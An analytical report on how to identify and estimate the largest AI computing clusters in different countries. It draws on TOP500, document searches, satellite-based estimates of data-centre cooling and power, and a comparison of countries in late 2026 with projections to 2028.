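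A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, uses the same kind of problem but allows shorter number formats for much of the work. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists LineShine as only fourth on it in June, with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine in Japan with Nvidia B200 chips, had 6% of LineShine's speed on LINPACK but 42% on HPL-MxP. HPL-MxP indicates AI performance better than LINPACK does, but few owners have adopted it.

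The table compares the June 2026 ranking with peak 16-bit speed. The peaks for JUPITER, Eagle and Isambard-AI use chip counts worked out from the number of cores.

| Machine | Country | TOP500 rank | LINPACK (exaFLOP/s) | 16-bit dense peak (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 1 | 2.198 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| El Capitan | United States | 2 | 1.809 | 4.4 × 10^19 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 5 | 1.000 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
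| Eagle | United States | 7 | 0.561 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 9 | 0.442 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 | United Kingdom | 13 | 0.217 | 5.0 × 10^18 |
| Colossus (March 2025) | United States | Not listed | None | 1.98 × 10^20 |

Eagle, in seventh place, has a higher 16-bit peak than the machine in first. The German machine in fifth has about twice LineShine's.

#### Missing machines

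The list's other problem is that owners decide whether to enter, and a better benchmark wouldn't fix that. A company with a large AI cluster has little reason to enter, because the test takes the machine and its engineers away from paying work and the result gives competitors information.

Colossus would probably have led the list even on LINPACK. Eagle reached 0.561 exaFLOP/s with 14,400 H100s. If performance rose in proportion to the number of chips, Colossus's 200,000 chips would reach 7.8 exaFLOP/s, about three and a half times LineShine's result. Very large machines lose some efficiency, but Colossus would still have come first with half that performance.

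The United States sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing centres and companies after they announced new machines, which gave Chinese owners a further reason to stay off the list. According to Pilz and colleagues, they stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention. LineShine has since been submitted, but TOP500 (2026) noted in November that no other big Chinese system had joined it. Counting entries by country is therefore no more reliable than looking at the top of the list. In November China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) put China seventh in the world by that count, but it was second in Pilz and colleagues' data on AI supercomputers.

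## Finding the largest cluster when owners do not disclose it

Many large clusters are missing from the TOP500, so an analyst has to look elsewhere for a country's largest. The two public methods are to search for documents that mention clusters and to estimate what a building contains from what is visible outside it.

### Searching documents

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset mainly from automated Google searches. They searched for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and added searches by country and year. From the more than 20,000 web pages they found, they used the language model GPT-4o to extract each cluster's name and the number and type of its chips. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand. They took further candidates from the TOP500, compilations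 of Chinese systems and a list of notable AI models.

The dataset has 825 entries, but Pilz and colleagues analyzed only 470 of them. The entries they removed included 113 systems that were only planned and 92 possible duplicates.

The remaining clusters in the dataset made up an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025, based on chip production and large companies' chip purchases. The dataset included about 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Companies that sell or rent out chips benefit from publicizing large installations, but companies that use their chips internally have less reason to do so.

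In another test, more relevant to a national compute frontier, they looked for a cluster in the dataset that could have hosted each of the 25 largest known training runs. They found one for only about half. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had no match. Since the largest runs need very large clusters, the dataset was missing some of the machines that matter most for this measure.

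Document search works better for public supercomputers, whose operators usually announce them and give a chip count. In a country without large AI companies, it may be the best method available. However, Pilz and colleagues usually had to date a system by the first report of it, which they expect came a few weeks or months after the system started running.

### Estimating a cluster from outside

The second method uses satellite images of cooling equipment. AI chips use a lot of electricity in a small space, and nearly all of it turns into heat. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The equipment that removes this heat is usually too big to fit indoors, so satellites can photograph it.

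Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched a database built on this method, which initially covered 13 American sites. The team still starts from news, company statements and social media, but an approximate location is often enough to find a site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

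Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when land clearing starts and roofs go on. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Permits can provide a separate estimate of power. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. But at the largest sites, the generators increasingly cover only part of the load.

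To estimate IT power, Epoch AI uses a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the team counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

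144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

The next step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for other equipment)

This overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that support the AI chips. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 for servers without Nvidia chips. It then multiplies the number of chips by their dense 8-bit rate.

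This step requires knowing which chips are inside, which satellites can't show. If the owner hasn't disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes the site contains the kinds of chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei began clearing land for three zones at Horinger in October 2023. Epoch AI left out the north zone because it saw enough cooling equipment for AI work only in the west and south zones. The table shows how Epoch AI dated the other two.

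| Date | Evidence | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 (projected) | Completion filing for Building 2 in September, plus three months to install servers | 216 | 104,000 |
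| 17 February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 under construction | 351 | 141,000 |

A turning fan appears as coloured smears in satellite images because the cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. Water vapour is another sign that cooling equipment is running. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4, which had its towers but still had a crane over it. Epoch AI didn't count Building 4 until May.

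These signs show that the cooling is running, but not how many racks are full. Epoch AI assumes about 76% occupancy, the reported rate for the wider Horinger New Area. If every rack were full, the August estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

Because Huawei owns the hardware, Epoch AI assumes that it uses its own chips: 104,700 of the Ascend 910C and 7,700 of the older 910B. The speed of the 910C is easy to check. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives a dense 16-bit rate of 300 petaFLOP/s for a system with 384 of them, or 7.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s each:

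104,700 × 7.8 × 10^14 = 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That equals about 83,000 H100s at 16 bits, close to Epoch AI's 8-bit figure of 81,000 for the whole site. The check supports the speed per chip, but the number of chips could still be wrong.

### How large the errors are

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in Horinger's estimated computing capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, and in its estimated IT power from 184 to 170 megawatts. The 9% cut in computing capacity is small for a site whose owner hasn't published a full inventory.

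On the same day, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000. The power estimate hardly changed (199 to 197 megawatts), so the error was in the types of chips. Epoch AI had assumed about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs but now thinks there are only about 23,000, alongside other Huawei chips and 84,000 of Nvidia's much slower H20s.

The type of chip matters because chips differ widely in efficiency. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Stargate Abilene in Texas, which uses Nvidia's B300, gets about 1,240. Even a perfect power estimate could therefore give a badly wrong figure for compute.

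Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their power use from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The Huawei revisions are consistent with both views. Images are good evidence of when a building opened and reasonable evidence of its power, but analysts need other evidence about the chips, such as a purchase record or a company statement.

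Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the available comparison figures, but the team had tuned the model partly on those same cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

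Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis gives 80% ranges for compute that extend by a factor of 1.3 in either direction for sites that have held the world record and 1.5 for other sites. The 1.5 range puts Horinger at roughly 54,000 to 122,000 H100-equivalents. The revision to Horinger's estimate was well within this range, but Wuhu's estimate was revised by a factor of 1.8, which is outside it.

### Why one missed site matters

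Missing data affects a total and a maximum differently. If a search finds half of a country's compute, the estimated total will be half the true value. The estimated maximum will still be correct if the search found the largest cluster. Otherwise it will be too low, and the data won't show by how much.

The June analysis covered about 26% of the world's AI compute, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so it was less likely to miss the largest one than if it had searched at random, with a 26% chance of finding each site and a 74% chance of missing it. It argues that there are unlikely to be many bigger sites left to find. This is reasonable, because a gigawatt of cooling equipment is hard to overlook and the companies building at that scale are well known.

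The coverage figure can't confirm that the largest cluster in the data is the largest that exists. The 15 million H100-equivalents outside the data would have been enough for about twenty sites as large as the leader at the time, Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI thinks its history of record-holding sites probably lacks at least one, and notes that it may have missed a large facility outside the United States. Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI put it at 44% across 86 sites in September and at 46% by 3 December, though the December estimate has a 90% range of 30–79%.

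The argument is weaker for a single country. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, but those under 100 megawatts are still easy to miss. With chips as efficient as those at Abilene, a site of almost 100 megawatts could match the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, which has about 124,000 H100-equivalents.

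Errors in the size estimates have the opposite effect, because the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a country has five sites of exactly 100,000 H100-equivalents, and each estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the highest estimate will typically be about 140,000. Analysts can't assume this cancels out the effect of missed sites. When the top estimates are close, reporting them together is better. For example, Epoch AI's June data put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 and the VNET site at 123,000, which is too close to say which is larger.

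### Secrecy and official totals in China

Apart from LineShine, China's big new systems are absent from the TOP500, and other public data on them is harder to check than data on American systems. In the July 2025 version of the *AI Supercomputers* dataset, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues left out the names of Chinese systems and rounded their specifications. They also withheld their search method for China, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later removed information or started serving malware. These precautions protect the sources but prevent outsiders from checking whether two entries describe the same machine.

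Smuggling makes the largest cluster harder to identify because the owners of smuggled chips have a reason to hide them. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. From above, a building full of smuggled Nvidia chips would look much like one full of slower Chinese chips, so the satellite method could seriously underestimate its computing power. If all 100,000 were H100s in one place, they would form a larger cluster than Horinger, but there is no evidence that anyone has gathered them together.

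Official figures don't help much, because they usually cover the whole country. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives a national total of 788 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision in June 2025, from data released at a Chinese industry conference. If this is a dense rate, it equals about 800,000 H100s. More than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres, and the total doesn't show how much compute each had. China's largest cluster at that date can't have exceeded this total, but the total is many times the capacity of any known site.

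Chinese announcements often omit the number format, which also varies between official figures. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaFLOP/s for 2025, measured on 32-bit numbers. The H100's ordinary 32-bit rate is about a fifteenth of its dense 16-bit rate, so reaching the target would take about 4.5 million H100s. The target and the figure above probably follow different counting rules, and comparing them would not show whether China met its target.

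### Operating and planned capacity

An announcement can also make a country's frontier look much higher than it is. In September 2025, Huawei presented a design for the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, with 500,000 chips. CGTN (2025) reported that Huawei's Eric Xu said it would have 1.3 times the computing power of Colossus. But the SuperCluster was a product Huawei planned to sell, and it adds nothing to China's figure until someone installs one and turns it on.

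Even sites under construction are hard to predict. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a data centre at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. In its June data, Epoch listed no operating compute at Stargate UAE in November 2025 and projected 250,000 H100-equivalents for 1 December 2026 and 2 million for January 2028. After a projected date passes, the analyst still needs a new image or announcement before counting the capacity as operating.

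#### A ranking that failed

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the American data centre company TRG Datacenters, shows what can happen without these checks. It ranks countries by total AI compute, with the United States first at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second at 23.1 million, and China seventh at 400,000. The Emirati newspaper The National repeated the ranking in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025).

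TRG's Emirati figure of about 23 million H100-equivalents can't be right for 2025. Epoch AI estimated that customers worldwide had received about 15 million by late that year. TRG also credits the country with only 188,000 chips, so each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s. The total would average 2.9 million H100-equivalents for each of the eight Emirati clusters in the table, far more than any single data centre had in November 2026.

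Planned sites are the most likely reason. TRG Datacenters took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset, which included planned systems, while Pilz and colleagues had kept only 470. If TRG started from the same 825 entries, it left out 79, so its table must still have included at least 34 of the 113 planned systems, though the dataset may have changed a little before TRG used it. Entries for planned sites often have a power or performance figure but no chip count, which would also explain why TRG listed so few chips for so much compute.

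Planned sites may not fully explain the Emirati total, however. Stargate UAE would account for less than a tenth of it, even at the 2 million H100-equivalents projected for 2028. The table also lists 6,400 megawatts for the country, which implies about 3,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly three times the figure for Abilene. Larger announcements, duplicate entries or optimistic assumptions about future chips could explain the difference, but the table doesn't show which. Comparing the Emirati total with the world total would have been enough to reject it.

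### Checklist for reporting a figure

- Name the site and give the number format. For Horinger, this would be 81,000 H100-equivalents on the dense 8-bit definition, or about 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

- Give a range and its probability, such as 54,000 to 122,000 with 80% confidence.

- Date the evidence as well as the estimate. Epoch AI's latest image of Horinger is from 20 August 2026, and the estimate itself changed on 6 November.

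- Report only operating capacity in the main figure. List Building 2 at Horinger separately, as about 23,000 H100-equivalents expected on 22 December 2026.

- Say how you know the power and how you know the chips. At Horinger, the chip types are an inference from the owner's identity.

- Write "largest known cluster" unless the country has a complete register, and describe where you searched. Include any site whose range overlaps with the leader's.

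- Divide the compute by the number of chips and by the power. If either result is far above what current chips can do, look for planned sites, sparse rates or a mistake in the units.

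## Comparing countries in late 2026

The largest known AI site in the United States has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 2.5 times as many as the largest in Malaysia and 12 times as many as the largest in China. The table below counts sites by location, treats each campus as one cluster, and includes only capacity that is probably operating.

| Country | Site (chip owner) | Chips | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | 16-bit dense peak (FLOP/s) | IT power (MW) | Date of estimate |
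|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | B200, B300 | 1,475,000 | 1.46 × 10^21 | 1,246 | 27 Nov 2026 |
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya (unknown) | H100, B300 | 584,000 | 5.8 × 10^20 | 473 | 2 Oct 2026 |
| China | VNET Bayin Ulanqab (possibly ByteDance) | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 221 | 30 Oct 2026 |
| Indonesia | Oracle Batam (probably Oracle) | B200, B300 | 84,000 | 8.3 × 10^19 | 72 | Apr 2026 |
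| Norway | CoreWeave Norway (CoreWeave) | B200 | 51,000 | 5.0 × 10^19 | 42 | Apr 2026 |
| Australia | Southgate Melbourne (Firmus) | B300 | 46,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 41 | Aug 2026 |
| Portugal (EU) | Sines (Nscale) | B300 (assumed) | 32,000 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 28 (assumed) | Apr 2026 |
| Japan | CHIE-4 (SoftBank) | B200 | At least 8,000 | At least 8 × 10^18 | – | June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI (University of Bristol) | GH200 | 5,400 | 5.4 × 10^18 | – | June 2026 |
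| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE (probably G42) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 Nov 2026 |

The figures come from Epoch AI, except those for Japan and the United Kingdom. Those for Indonesia, Norway and Australia come from a copy of Epoch's data that Globaia (2026) made on 4 September. The 16-bit column is the number of H100-equivalents times the H100's 16-bit rate, except for the Chinese site, where it is about 162,000 chips times the Ascend 910C's 16-bit rate.

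Sines is the largest known site in the European Union, with peak FLOP/s over a third higher than that of Germany's public JUPITER machine. The figures for its chips and power are assumptions based on an American site with almost exactly the same estimated compute.

The Japanese and British figures are minimums, because companies in either country may have larger clusters not on the TOP500 list. CHIE-4 reached about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s on LINPACK, which uses 64-bit numbers. Each B200 can perform at most 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s at that precision, so CHIE-4 must have at least 3,300 of them.

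### Two figures for Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed an estimated operating capacity of 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts on 12 August 2026. By 27 November, the estimate was 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts. The later estimate is the right one for a comparison in late 2026 because it also covers only operating capacity.

The increase appears to come from new hardware rather than a new assumption about the old hardware. It works out at 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, close to the ratio at Stargate Abilene, which uses B300s. It also takes the site about halfway to the 1,824,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had projected for February 2027. The figure may soon be out of date again, because Elon Musk announced in early November that the project would add two data centres in Southaven, Mississippi, by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Spam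 и Gun Range* (2026).

Comparisons published before late November use the smaller figure for Colossus 2's capacity. With the newer figure, Horinger has 5.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2 instead of 7%.

Colossus 2 is less clearly a single cluster. SpaceX's stock market filing, which Epoch AI quotes, describes a first cluster of 110,000 processors, a second of the same size, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI also lists SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company), Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as its users. If the three phases can't be used together for one training run, the largest single cluster is the expansion, with about 556,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly less than the whole Nusajaya campus has, though the buildings there may be just as separate.

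### Which Chinese site leads

VNET's campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is China's largest known site on current estimates. Two other sites dropped below it when Epoch AI revised its assumptions about their chips. Epoch AI's data listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in June, but its *Alibaba Zhangbei* entry listed only 32,000 in July, on the assumption that the site uses Nvidia's slow H20 chips. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site to 53,000 in November for a similar reason.

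For Horinger, the remaining candidate, Cottier and Bye estimate 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), a condensed version of Epoch AI's report of 6 November. They searched the main Chinese data centre hubs and found only two other sites, VNET and Wuhu, likely to match or slightly exceed it. The cut to Wuhu's estimate rules out Wuhu.

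VNET has roughly an 80% chance of being larger than Horinger, if each estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent. This assumes the chip types are right, but they are the least certain part of the estimate. If VNET's 221 megawatts powered H20s, as at Zhangbei, the campus would have only about 42,000 H100-equivalents and Horinger would lead.

Epoch AI identifies ByteDance as the owner but labels this speculative. Better evidence about the owner would help to identify the chips. Cao and Cai (2026), in *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance*, report that ByteDance ordered about 500 megawatts from VNET's data centres in China. This makes ByteDance a plausible tenant at Ulanqab but doesn't confirm that it is one.

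The order also changes if a cluster has to fit inside one building. Horinger's largest building has about 40,000 H100-equivalents, while the two largest at VNET have about 36,000 each.

#### Two larger claims

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data centre and switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* repeats the report, which relies on one unnamed source. A gigawatt of chips as efficient as Horinger's would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, so Z.ai would match VNET with only a quarter of the site running and could already have China's largest cluster. But Cottier and Bye's search, published four months later, didn't name it among the likely leaders. Until an image or a company filing shows how much of the site is running, it belongs in a note beside the Chinese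 figure.

The second claim is easier to dismiss. In August, the state newspaper Global Times announced the opening of Envision's Galaxy campus, also at Ulanqab, under the headline *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026). Envision said the campus had room for a million GPUs and a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI counts 118 megawatts in operation there since 1 November, with 48,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of Colossus 2.

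Huawei's sales roughly limit how large a Chinese cluster built from its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, could be. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. Together, these chips would equal about 690,000 H100s, less than half of Colossus 2.

### Malaysia and the UAE

Malaysia would still rank above China if the main doubts about Nusajaya proved correct. If the last four buildings are still empty, the campus has 282,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice VNET's total. If only single buildings count, Nusajaya's largest has about 75,000, compared with 40,000 at Horinger.

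The UAE has no confirmed figure yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* page listed the site as under construction on 23 November and projected 253,000 H100-equivalents for 1 December, but the page's latest satellite image is from November 2025. If the first phase is running, the UAE would move past China into third place.

Counting clusters by who owns the chips would give the UAE a figure now. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, has an estimated 72,000 H100-equivalents at Lake Mariner in New York State, according to the data that Globaia copied. A drone video in May showed no fans turning at the newer of its two buildings, which holds most of that capacity.

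### How fast the largest cluster has grown

Pilz and colleagues found that the peak speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew roughly 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI finds faster growth since August 2024, with the record for a single data centre growing 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months.

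Much of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of measure. The 2.5-fold rate is for 16-bit performance and includes public machines. Pilz and colleagues' 3.2-fold rate, for company-owned systems at 8 bits, is closer to what Epoch AI measures and also means a doubling about every seven months.

The trend has continued since Epoch AI published it in June. Its fitted line starts at 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and extending it to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 million, slightly below the estimate for Colossus 2. Most of the growth comes from larger sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year comes from chips that do more work per watt.

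Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation for June 2026 was 500,000 H100-equivalents in a single AI supercomputer. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 reached 1,112,000 on 15 June, more than double the extrapolation if all of Colossus 2 counts as one supercomputer. Its largest phase alone, at 556,000, is only 11% above the extrapolation.

The list of past record holders can also be revised. In Epoch AI's June data, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio led the world in late May with 760,000 H100-equivalents. An early November version of Epoch AI's ranking left it out of the top five, where fifth place had 637,000, so the estimate for Prometheus must have fallen. By the end of November, it was back in the top five, in fourth place with 770,000. A growth rate fitted to many sites is less sensitive to such revisions than a claim about who led in a given month.

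### From public machines to companies

Governments owned the fastest AI machines until recently. Summit, at an American national laboratory, led in 2019. China's state-funded Sunway OceanLight, which never appeared on the TOP500 list, led in 2021.

Companies then far outspent public laboratories. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the AI supercomputer performance in their data rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. El Capitan was 22% as fast as the fastest AI cluster in March 2025, and is now about 3% as fast as Colossus 2.

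Since August 2024, every record-holding cluster in Epoch AI's data has belonged to an American company. The lead changed hands six times between June 2025 and June 2026, moving among Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI. A six-month-old table will therefore probably list the wrong American site first and understate the leader's size, but it will still have the right country in first place.

### Largest cluster and national total

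China has far more AI compute than Malaysia. The Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would together outperform the whole Nusajaya campus, even without counting China's Nvidia chips. Yet Malaysia ranks higher by largest cluster, because it has one very large campus while China's known capacity is spread over many smaller ones.

The gap between the United States and China also depends heavily on the measure and the date.

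| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known site, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 470,000 | 123,000 | 3.8 |
| Largest known site, November 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 1,475,000 | 123,000 | 12 |
| Share of world AI compute, 2025 | About 70% | About 15% | About 5 |
| Power of all data centres, end of 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | At most 2.3 |

The shares of AI compute are Epoch AI estimates that Tao cites. The power figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). They measure the electrical capacity of all of each country's data centres, without separating AI chips from ordinary web servers.

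The ratio between the largest American and Chinese sites tripled in eleven months, and all of the change came from the American side. Epoch AI's estimate for VNET has stayed at 123,000 since December 2025, when the campus's fourth building opened. The gap between the national totals can't have widened nearly as much, since Huawei kept selling chips and other Chinese sites opened. One delayed building can greatly change the figure for a country's largest cluster, so a single ratio is poor evidence of how two countries' AI industries are changing. National totals, or measurements of the largest site at several dates, are better evidence.

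### Plans to 2028

None of the capacity in the next table counts towards a national compute frontier yet.

| Country | Site | Projected H100-equivalents | Expected | Projection made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | Feb 2027 | Aug 2026 |
| United States | Goodnight (Google) | 2,000,000 | Oct 2027 | June 2026 |
| United States | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 | Jan 2028 | June 2026 |
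| United States | Stargate Shackelford (OpenAI) | 4,200,000 | Late 2028 | 2026 |
| Portugal (EU) | Sines | 470,000 | Sept 2027 | June 2026 |
| China | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 388,000 | Sept 2027 | Oct 2026 |
| China | Huawei Horinger | 141,000 | Feb 2028 | Nov 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | 2,021,000 | Jan 2028 | Nov 2026 |

The Shackelford projection is from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the project's American sites. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

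If these plans hold, the American lead over China will shrink to about fivefold in autumn 2027, when VNET finishes its next buildings, and then widen again as Hyperion opens. Sines would also overtake VNET, giving an EU country a larger cluster than any now projected in China. China may have other large projects that no one has estimated in this way. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek is planning a massive data centre at Ulanqab.

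The dates deserve some scepticism. Five of the American projections that Epoch AI published in June have already come due:

- Colossus 2 was on time, reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June.

- Stargate Abilene reached 1 million on 1 November. That matches the projection to the day, so the database may simply have followed its own forecast.

- Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 820,000 about four months late.

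- Prometheus should have had 1 million by October and had 770,000 at the end of November.

- The Cedar Rapids data centre should have had 990,000 by mid-November, but two weeks later it was not among the top five, where fifth place had 769,000.

Stargate UAE is the least certain plan in the table. According to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), Iran named the project as a target, and Reuters reported in September that the UAE was replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Epoch AI's projection of 2 million H100-equivalents still assumes a gigawatt in one place. The new design could give the country the same total AI compute, but its largest cluster would be much smaller.

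## Converting peak FLOP/s into the largest possible training run

The compute that a cluster can put into one training run is its peak speed, times the share of that speed that does useful work, times the length of the run:

training compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Consider a cluster of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus 2 in summer 2026. Suppose it trains on 16-bit numbers for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

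1.1 million × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.09 × 10^21 FLOP/s

1.09 × 10^21 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP

For Huawei's Horinger site, the same assumptions give:

8.2 × 10^19 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

With the 1,475,000 H100-equivalents it had in late November, Colossus 2 could reach 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Horinger would need about 1,330 days to reach that total.

### Which input matters most

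Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the cluster of 1.1 million.

| Input | Low value | High value | Training compute (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 22 days | 262 days | 8.3 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^27 | 12 |
| Utilisation | 13% | 50% | 1.2 × 10^27 to 4.7 × 10^27 | 3.8 |
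| Peak speed | 1.3 times lower | 1.3 times higher | 2.9 × 10^27 to 4.9 × 10^27 | 1.7 |

Duration matters most when estimating the largest run on a single cluster, and much less when comparing countries, because both can train for the same number of days. If they do, the gap between these two clusters is 13-fold at equal utilisation and 27-fold if Horinger's utilisation is only 20%. Training on 8-bit numbers would at most double each figure.

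### Measured utilisation

Developers usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations that the model's mathematics requires divided by the number that the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Training requires roughly six operations per active parameter (a weight that the model uses) for each token (a word or part of a word), with two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. Many recent models are sparse, or "mixture-of-experts", models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks and so leave most of their parameters inactive for that token.

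Even a single chip can't reach its stated peak. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests in which H100s reached 700–750 teraFLOP/s on large matrix multiplications, or 70–75% of that peak. A training run at 40% MFU therefore already gets more than half of the speed achievable in practice.

Published training runs differ widely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives an unusually detailed account of training a sparse model on Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Neurograf v1* (2026) covers a family of small Romanian models, and *Mecellem Models* (2026) covers Turkish models for legal text. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a sparse model with 718 billion parameters that Huawei trained on its own Ascend chips.

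| Model | Published | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, main training | Nov 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% when running steadily, 18% on average |
| Beam, training on longer texts | Nov 2026 | GB300 | 7.7–13.7% |
| Neurograf, 0.16 to 6 billion parameters | Oct 2026 | 4 H100 | 12–51% |
| Mecellem, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | Jan 2026 | H100 | 19–21% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | 30% |

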